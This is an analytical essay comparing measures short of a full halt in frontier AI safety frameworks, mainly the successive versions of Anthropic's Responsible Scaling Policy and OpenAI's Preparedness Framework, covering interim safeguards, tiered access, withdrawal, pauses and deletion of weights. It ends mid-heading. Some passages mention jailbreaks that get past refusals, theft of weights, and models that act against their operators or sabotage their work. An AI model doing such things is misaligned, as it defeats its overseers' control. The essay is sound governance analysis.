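# Intermediate responses short of a full halt in frontier AI safety frameworks

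## The choices between releasing a model and halting work on it

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make one of its models dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published frameworks. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's *Transparency in Frontier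 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

Most of these frameworks rely on conditional commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or training if it needs time to put them in place. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the paper's example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with that ability only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model only where terrorists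 would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

Both requirements are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways of prompting them ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusals. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also run the model and train the refusals away.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Testers can't check directly by having novices build and release a weapon with the model's help, so they use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near, but it may then have to apply safeguards to a model that turns out not to need them.

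Carnegie says a developer should not deploy "or even store" a model until its safeguards are ready, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. The companies that signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) accepted a looser standard. They agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, stays below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they agreed not to develop or deploy it at all. That wording leaves developers considerable room for measures short of a halt, and they have adopted such measures.

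### Four things a developer can stop

A developer that promises to stop may mean that it will stop training the model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or keeping its weights. The California statute covers all four activities because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

Each activity carries a different risk. Release exposes a model to customers who may misuse it. A model used only internally can still do damage if it acts against its operators' wishes while writing code and running experiments on the company's own systems. Further training can produce a more dangerous model that needs stronger security than the company has in place. Thieves can steal a model even when nobody is using or training it. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) says that Anthropic's first policy used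 "containment" measures for the risks of merely possessing a model and "deployment" measures for the risks of using it.

Companies make different commitments about each decision. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six contain both. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards and pauses further capabilities development if it cannot achieve the necessary security. OpenAI (2023) described an earlier arrangement that covered only one of the four decisions. A board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft approved the deployment of models above a certain level of capability but did not rule on whether to train them.

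Here, a full halt means stopping both the use of a model and the training of equally capable models until a stated condition is met, though the model's weights remain stored.

### How partial release developed

Developers held back part of a model's capability before the frameworks existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes. At first it released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (or weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size), because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November.

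According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation during those nine months. It also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study topics such as extremist misuse and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI's staff found people talking about misuse but very little actual misuse, though they admitted that state-sponsored groups would be hard to observe. This finding doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

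The limits of staged release are clearer. Two groups of students independently replicated GPT-2, and one published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that once OpenAI had described the model and released its smaller versions, secrecy would no longer hold back a motivated actor. Staged release also fails if the withheld model leaks early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

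OpenAI had to decide when to release GPT-2's weights, but *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for not releasing a model's weights at all. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it there without giving them a copy. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who can do what with the model, either through how the developer builds it or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface.

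Shevlane argues that sharing software selectively is a problem because no amount of information lets a user do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw a capability if it proves harmful, which is much harder once other people have copies.

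O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, took up that power to withdraw and asked how a developer should use it when a model already on the market turns out to be dangerous. Their list of responses has five categories:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or removing a dangerous skill;
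- restrictions on use cases, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which runs from removing the model from the market to destroying it.

They meant developers to combine these measures according to the threat. They also hoped that having a range of targeted measures would make companies more willing to act, since a complete shutdown hurts customers who have come to depend on a model. The scheme works only for models whose developer controls access. It also assumes the model is already in use, and none of the measures stops the training of a successor.

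### The options in order of severity

Developers have since extended the list to cover training and the period before release. The order below is rough, because customers may not notice an option that places a heavy burden on the developer.

*Interim safeguards* are temporary measures that a developer uses until the safeguards its framework requires are ready. Anthropic's policy in force in late 2025 included examples such as blocking a model's responses, switching to a weaker model for one subject, and keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. Developers often block responses with a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for dangerous content. Interim safeguards limit what people can extract or steal while the model stays in service and training continues, so they are adequate only if they work about as well as the required safeguards.

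*Tiered access* means giving users different capabilities or safeguards depending on how far the developer has vetted them. Trusted users are people or organisations that receive extra capability or fewer safeguards after vetting. Microsoft's framework, for example, provides for sharing a novel model with defined groups of trusted users before general release. This reduces the number of people who can reach the dangerous capability but does not reduce the capability itself. Its protection also depends on the security of users' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a company considers keeping its approved customers online during an attack but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

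A developer can instead release a *restricted version* or a *capability-reduced version* of the model. A restricted version keeps the dangerous capability but has safeguards that block most users from accessing it, while a capability-reduced version has less of the capability to begin with. A successful jailbreak of a restricted version gives the attacker the full capability, which a reduced version doesn't contain. Developers can attempt a reduction by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by trying to erase a skill after training, but it is often unclear whether they have removed the skill or only suppressed it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, a standard technique, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Releasing either version does not address the risks from an unrestricted or more capable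 model that the developer keeps for itself.

*De-deployment* means withdrawing a released model, usually by replacing it with a less capable one. It ends customers' access but need not affect internal use, further training or the stored weights. Customers may find that their applications break or may move to a competitor, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. A model that thousands of businesses have built on would be much harder to withdraw.

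In a *partial pause*, the developer stops some training runs, tests or internal uses while other work continues. This limits only the risks of the work that has stopped, and customers may notice no change. In 2023 the British government advised developers to prepare to pause training runs and to reduce access to released models. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest that developers and governments consider whether service contracts need to allow for such pauses.

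*Deletion of weights* is the most drastic measure and the only one that ends storage of the model. If the developer destroys every copy it has, customers and staff can no longer use the model, and nobody can steal it later. Deletion does not affect copies that have already been stolen, and the developer still has the data and know-how to train a similar model.

### Which risks each option addresses

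The table compares the options and a full halt on three risks. The entries follow from the definitions above and assume that each option works as intended.

| Option | Misuse by customers | Theft of weights | Harmful action by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | Yes, if they cover use | Only if they cover security | Only if they cover the model's own actions |
| Tiered access | Yes, among unvetted users | Hardly | Hardly |
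| Restricted version | Yes, until a jailbreak succeeds | No | Hardly |
| Capability-reduced version | Yes | Only if no fuller copy exists | Partly, if the action needs the missing skill |
| De-deployment | Yes | No | Only outside the company |
| Partial pause | No | Not for existing weights | Yes, in the work that stops |
| Deletion of weights | Yes | Yes, for copies not yet stolen | Yes, for that model |
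| Full halt | Yes | Not for existing weights | Yes, while it lasts |

The options that limit customers do little about the other two risks. A thief who breaks into the developer's servers gets the underlying model without the classifiers and account checks. METR therefore treats deployment safeguards as effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure. One small exception is that having fewer customers reduces the chances for outsiders to partly copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, lists this kind of copying among the threats it guards against.

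A model can itself act harmfully during a training run or a test, before there are any customers to restrict. Vetting customers addresses this risk only indirectly, by reducing the number of outside settings in which the model operates. Some of the other restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues list would do more, because they constrain the model rather than the customer. A developer can stop the model from setting itself new sub-goals, or cut its access to the web and to other software. But if the developer applies those limits only to the product it sells, they don't constrain the copy its own researchers are running.

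## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026: interim measures, withdrawal and pause

Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It later added a series of measures to try before withdrawing a model. Since February 2026, the policy has contained neither a general promise to pause nor that series of measures.

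### Version 1.0: stopping short of the threshold

Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

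Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without any improvement in methods. The company designed the tests to trigger a warning well before a model reached the real danger level, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model triggered a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. Staff would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better test and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place, however long that took.

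Even the strictest version of Anthropic's policy included intermediate measures in case the margin failed. If a model passed the next level during training, staff would lock down access to its weights and executives would meet to decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected the margin to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

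A pause under version 1.0 could mean a full halt for the new model, but customers would have kept the older ones. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying partners with their existing models during it.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

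The sixfold margin proved hard to measure. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and version 2.0 of the policy, published that month, dropped the figure. A company that can't be confident of stopping before a threshold has to decide what to do with a model that has already crossed it.

### Version 2.2: what happens when safeguards are late

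Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the fullest answer to that question. By then, "ASL-3" referred to a set of safeguards with two parts. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires protecting the model's weights against most attackers, though not against states that specifically target the company.

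Anthropic must apply both standards to a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company must apply only the security standard, but it must also make a written case that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it.

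Section 6.2 applies when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic cannot implement them immediately. The company must act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic first looks for interim measures, which must provide "the same level of assurance" as the standard they stand in for while being faster or simpler to implement. A crude measure such as blocking responses can be very safe and quick to arrange, but it makes the product worse for people with innocent questions. This loss of usefulness is a reason not to make such a measure the standard, but Anthropic accepts it to gain time.

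Under footnote 12, Anthropic will choose whichever option changes customers' experience least among those that satisfy the safety criteria. This rule is sensible if the company can tell which options satisfy them. But assurance is a matter of judgement, and the company will rarely be able to show that two measures are equally safe. If it picks the less disruptive one whenever both seem good enough, it will sometimes pick a measure that is slightly too weak.

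If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must impose "stronger restrictions". For a deployment problem, Anthropic withdraws the model and replaces it with one below the threshold. It may restore the withdrawn model once that model meets the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. For a security problem, Anthropic deletes the model's weights.

A separate rule requires a pause in training, but only when the required security is missing. While a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard and the standard is not in place, Anthropic will not train other models of comparable or greater capability. Staff monitor each model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and pause if its effective compute equals or exceeds that of the model that needs the standard. Under footnote 13, training can continue once the company meets the security standard, whether or not it has met the deployment standard.

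That is much narrower than the document's introduction, where Anthropic describes its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Someone who read only the introduction would expect any serious gap in safeguards to stop training.

### Two months late: a worked example

Suppose Anthropic finds in March that a new model can give significant help with biological weapons. Anthropic's security already meets the ASL-3 standard, but the classifiers needed to meet the deployment standard will not be ready until May.

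If the company has not yet released the model, it can wait. If it is already selling the model, or wants to start in March, it needs an interim measure, such as blocking all answers about biology or sending biology questions to an older model. If heavier monitoring would give the same assurance with less disruption, it is preferable under footnote 12. The company's deployment standards cover employees as well as customers, so it would also need controls on how staff use the model. If no interim measure is adequate, the company withdraws the model from sale until May.

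Training continues during the delay. Anthropic could spend March and April building a more capable successor, as long as it kept testing for the next set of thresholds. It would lose some sales but very little research time.

If the classifiers are instead ready in March and the security in May, Anthropic may keep the weights on an isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard, and must delete them if no interim protection is adequate. Meanwhile, it cannot train any model as capable as this one. The isolated network doesn't clearly end that pause, which lasts until Anthropic has implemented the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the model in training. One could argue that a network meeting the standard is sufficient for a model trained entirely inside it, but section 6.2 does not settle the point.

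Section 6.2 does not require Anthropic to withdraw a model because its security measures are late, as long as the interim storage is adequate, so customers might notice no change. However, Anthropic would have to run the model from inside the isolated network, which seems difficult for a product with many users.

So neither delay by itself leads to a full halt unless Anthropic has to delete the weights. If Anthropic keeps the weights, it halts fully only when both standards are late and it finds that no interim measure could make customers' use of the model safe enough.

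Tying training to security alone makes some sense, because withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it but does not prevent its theft. But the rule does little about harmful action by the model itself. For a model that can automate research, the main safeguard against that risk is the written case about the model's goals, which belongs to neither standard, and footnote 13 appears to let training continue without it.

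### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures. The officer is a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the company implements the policy. The two then share their plan with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect some of the directors. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the plan.

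One worry is that the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, which a withdrawal would reduce. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, propose a remedy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their review of the policy's third version. They suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability, which they think would add little burden and make the company noticeably more accountable.

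The wording of version 2.2 supports their concern. When Anthropic has met the ASL-3 standards in full, the two executives must share their decision with the board and the Trust before moving forward. They must also seek feedback from staff and outside experts, and on high-stakes issues they will "likely" do so before deciding. For interim measures, section 6.2 requires them only to share the plan, with no deadline. The board therefore has a weaker guarantee when safeguards are late, which is the riskier case. Directors could still object to a bad plan once they learned of it, and the board can put pressure on the chief executive in other ways, but the policy doesn't require anyone to wait for them.

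### "Rarely be necessary"

In version 2.2, Anthropic predicted that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections were available. It had made a similar forecast about withdrawal in 2023, but based it on the safety margin, which it had dropped by version 2.2.

The forecast is believable for deployment but less so for security. A developer can nearly always block more requests, or a whole subject if the danger is confined to it. Blocking gets harder when the dangerous skill is difficult to separate from what customers pay for, as is often true of programming. The only example of an interim security measure is a network that itself meets the ASL-3 standard, and a company that is late with its security may be late with that too.

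The forecast also depends on who judges whether an interim measure gives the same assurance, and the judges are the executives who would otherwise have to withdraw the model. Stronger restrictions could therefore be rare because interim measures work well or because the executives accept measures that are too weak, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

The policy has had little testing in practice. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

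### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that reaching one would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but when its models approached thresholds, no one could establish whether they had passed them. The models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

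Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for more advanced models on its own. The research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security levels for model weights, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

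The central argument concerns collective action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. This position differs sharply from the 2023 footnote, under which other companies' dangerous models were no excuse.

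Williams and Freund report a further reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Declaring it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had reason to interpret doubtful evidence favourably, which could mislead the public about the risk. In a longer defence that they cite, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, calls the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally its biggest change. He also emphasises how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and considers sufficient regulation unlikely.

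The incentive is real, but the evidence that it affected Anthropic's decisions is mixed. With biological weapons, the company erred towards caution and applied ASL-3 safeguards when it could not rule the danger out. But it could apply those safeguards without a long pause, so this is little evidence of how it would have behaved if a long pause had been the alternative. A harder case came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was getting more difficult and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would not have caused a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, but the company would have had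 to produce the written case about the model's goals. It did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which partly overlaps with what that case would have covered.

### What survives in the current text

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, retains tiered access more clearly than any other intermediate step. Anthropic commits, regardless of what competitors do, to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers and controlled exemptions for trusted users. Version 3.0 removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the listed risks.

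The policy now has no counterpart to Section 6.2. It no longer includes a rule for interim measures, a duty to withdraw a model if those measures fail, an instruction to delete weights, or a requirement to pause training when security measures are not ready in time.

Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It will keep its practices in line with the report or disclose noteworthy deviations. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this expressly excludes temporary changes, and delays in safeguards are usually temporary. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose such a delay, possibly months afterwards, whereas version 2.2 required an equally good substitute until the safeguard was ready.

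In the March example, the executives would therefore have no set sequence of steps to follow. The company would have to disclose that it was failing to maintain its promised protections, but the executives would decide whether to block biology questions, withdraw the model or do neither. Williams and Freund likewise find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

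The board and the Trust must now both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. This requirement partly answers the criticism about who decides, but the chief executive and the officer still make the decision in every other case.

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic, which set the goal and judged the result itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date.

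Promises to delay survive only in an appendix about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once it believes it has lost its significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
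- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automated research. Helping people make biological weapons would not by itself make a model highly capable, so it would not trigger either promise to delay. The promises also depend on Anthropic knowing a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Companies have reasons to keep both secret, and I suspect the required evidence will rarely be available.

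Version 3.1, of April 2026, stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The company described this as a clarification. It adds very little, since nobody had suggested that a voluntary policy could prevent a company from pausing its own work. The current text goes slightly further, stating that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to improve the safety of its models in cases the appendix does not cover.

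### Was the pause commitment worth keeping?

Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. If Anthropic had kept it and given up revenue, that would have been a credible signal, since a company presumably wouldn't do so over a danger it didn't believe in, and the signal might have prompted others to act. They do not expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high but justifies deploying anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adopting the new reports.

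Williams and Freund are only moderately concerned because they had thought Anthropic unlikely to keep its promise to pause, and the second version of the policy had widened the emergency exception of 2023. Under that version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. The old policy thus started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if competitors lagged, while the new one starts from weaker requirements for future models, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Many readers had nonetheless taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

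They argue in its favour that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, or keep it and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the last, and point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protections. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative and their final one more favourable, though they say the outcome depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies respond.

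Anthropic's reasoning seems right about the training pause but less convincing about the rest of section 6.2. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and kept the duty to use an equivalent interim measure or withdraw the model. A company that blocks biology questions for two months loses some customers, but it can keep training models and doing safety research, so the collective action argument is much weaker. The company also has less incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequence is a temporary filter. Anthropic's stated reasons mostly concern safeguards for much more advanced models, and they don't explain why it needed to remove the sequence of interim measures and withdrawal for safeguards it already knew how to build.

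### A voluntary delay in late 2026

Within the year, Anthropic used its freedom to pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems to better protect model weights. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

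This partial pause goes beyond version 2.2 in one respect. Under that version, only inadequate security could stop training, whereas Amodei also wanted better alignment, meaning that the model should more reliably behave as its developers intend. The pause also counts against the prediction that a company without a pause commitment would never pause. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and it could have ended the pause early without breaking any promise in its policy.

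Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he would notice if safe development were impossible, or why he would then stop. Anthropic's 2023 thresholds were an attempt to settle in advance the question of noticing.

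## What other developers' frameworks provide between release and halt

OpenAI loosened its framework about ten months before Anthropic did. In 2023 it tied release to a fixed level of risk, and since April 2025 it has relied on a judgement about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Both versions allow a release limited to vetted users, but neither has a sequence like Anthropic's old one, in which interim measures were followed by withdrawal. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also allow limited release or internal use, though most cover it in a few sentences.

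### OpenAI's 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Staff were to grade each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

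In cybersecurity, a model that OpenAI rated medium might more than double the speed at which a skilled attacker carries out key tasks. A model rated high could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. A model rated critical could produce working attacks of every severity against all software projects. OpenAI had to bring a new model's rating down from high to medium before releasing it, and from critical to high before training it any further.

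This was a fixed limit because OpenAI had written down both the scale and the permitted score in advance. The rule made no exception for an especially useful model, or for when a competitor was less careful. OpenAI kept some discretion, since it called its thresholds "speculative" and its leadership approved changes to the scores. But to release a model that scored high with its safeguards on, an executive would have had to change the score or the rule, and either change would have left a record that the board could see.

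The 2023 rule still allowed responses between release and halt. OpenAI noted that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" might be enough to bring a model back to medium. It could also run a model only in restricted environments, and work that made a model safer could continue even when other development had to stop. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises OpenAI's leadership, was to prefer targeted measures and treat a pause as the last resort.

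However, OpenAI's way of measuring risk was poorly suited to trusted access. Staff were to score a safeguarded model by rerunning the capability tests on it. Vetting changes who can use a model but not its capabilities, so a model open to ten vetted laboratories would score the same as one open to everybody. Monitoring that catches a user after the model has answered would not affect the score either. OpenAI later called this method "flawed" and replaced it.

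### "Sufficiently minimize"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels and the post-mitigation score. A model now reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. By severe harm, OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a High model. For a Critical model, they must also do so during development.

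Staff list the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective it has to be. They put the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend more of them or "potential alternative deployment conditions".

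Between release and halt, OpenAI's framework relies mainly on a committee's recommendations, which should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". Anthropic's old policy had a similar preference, but only among measures that gave as much assurance as the required standard. OpenAI's committee has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

Suppose a skilled attacker can get dangerous help from a safeguarded model after a week of trying, and OpenAI usually bans such people within a few days. Under the 2023 rule, if testers had drawn out a high level of capability despite the safeguards, they would have had to score the model high, and OpenAI could not have sold it. Under version 2, the committee could decide that the week of effort and the bans together make severe harm unlikely enough to sell the model. That decision might well be right, but another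 committee could refuse on the same evidence, and both would have followed the framework.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts the directions for safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The review is more convincing. OpenAI added a procedure that should produce better evidence than rerunning capability tests, but it did not add a level of risk at which safeguards must be judged insufficient, and the safeguards it lists are explicitly illustrative.

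There is still a reasonable case for using judgement. A fixed limit is only as good as the scale it uses, and the 2023 scale could not account for vetting or monitoring, two of the more useful protections a company has. Version 2 can account for both, but outsiders can no longer check whether OpenAI kept its promise by comparing a score with a fixed limit.

Version 2 also lets competitors' behaviour affect the result. The committee considers the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already deployed. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

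### What OpenAI may do with a High model

OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three claims it might make about a release. One is robustness, meaning that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model. To support this claim, the company can release a restricted version, trained to refuse, or a capability-reduced version, made by filtering the training data and trying to erase specific knowledge. Another claim is usage monitoring, which includes blocking requests and banning accounts.

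The third claim, "trust-based access", is that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. To support this claim, OpenAI can verify identities, write special usage policies for trusted customers, cap their usage, or widen access in stages. OpenAI may rely on one claim or several, so it could in principle release a High model with few technical restrictions to a small enough group.

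OpenAI has since limited a model above the higher threshold to vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company built the model to find and exploit security flaws and released it to selected customers of an access tier for authorised security work.

The requirements also depend on the type of danger. A model that reaches High in biology or chemistry needs strong security, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment. One that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against harmful action by the model before large-scale internal use, so the requirements restrict OpenAI's own use as well as its customers'. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, and it then needs only the security controls.

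Version 2 says little about withdrawing a model. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not commit to taking the model down during the review or replacing it with a weaker one. This matters because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which are frequent and often visible, but less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first misuse anyone notices could already be large. In both cases, the argument depends on the company being ready to withdraw a popular product quickly.

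### A halt that ends when OpenAI writes a standard

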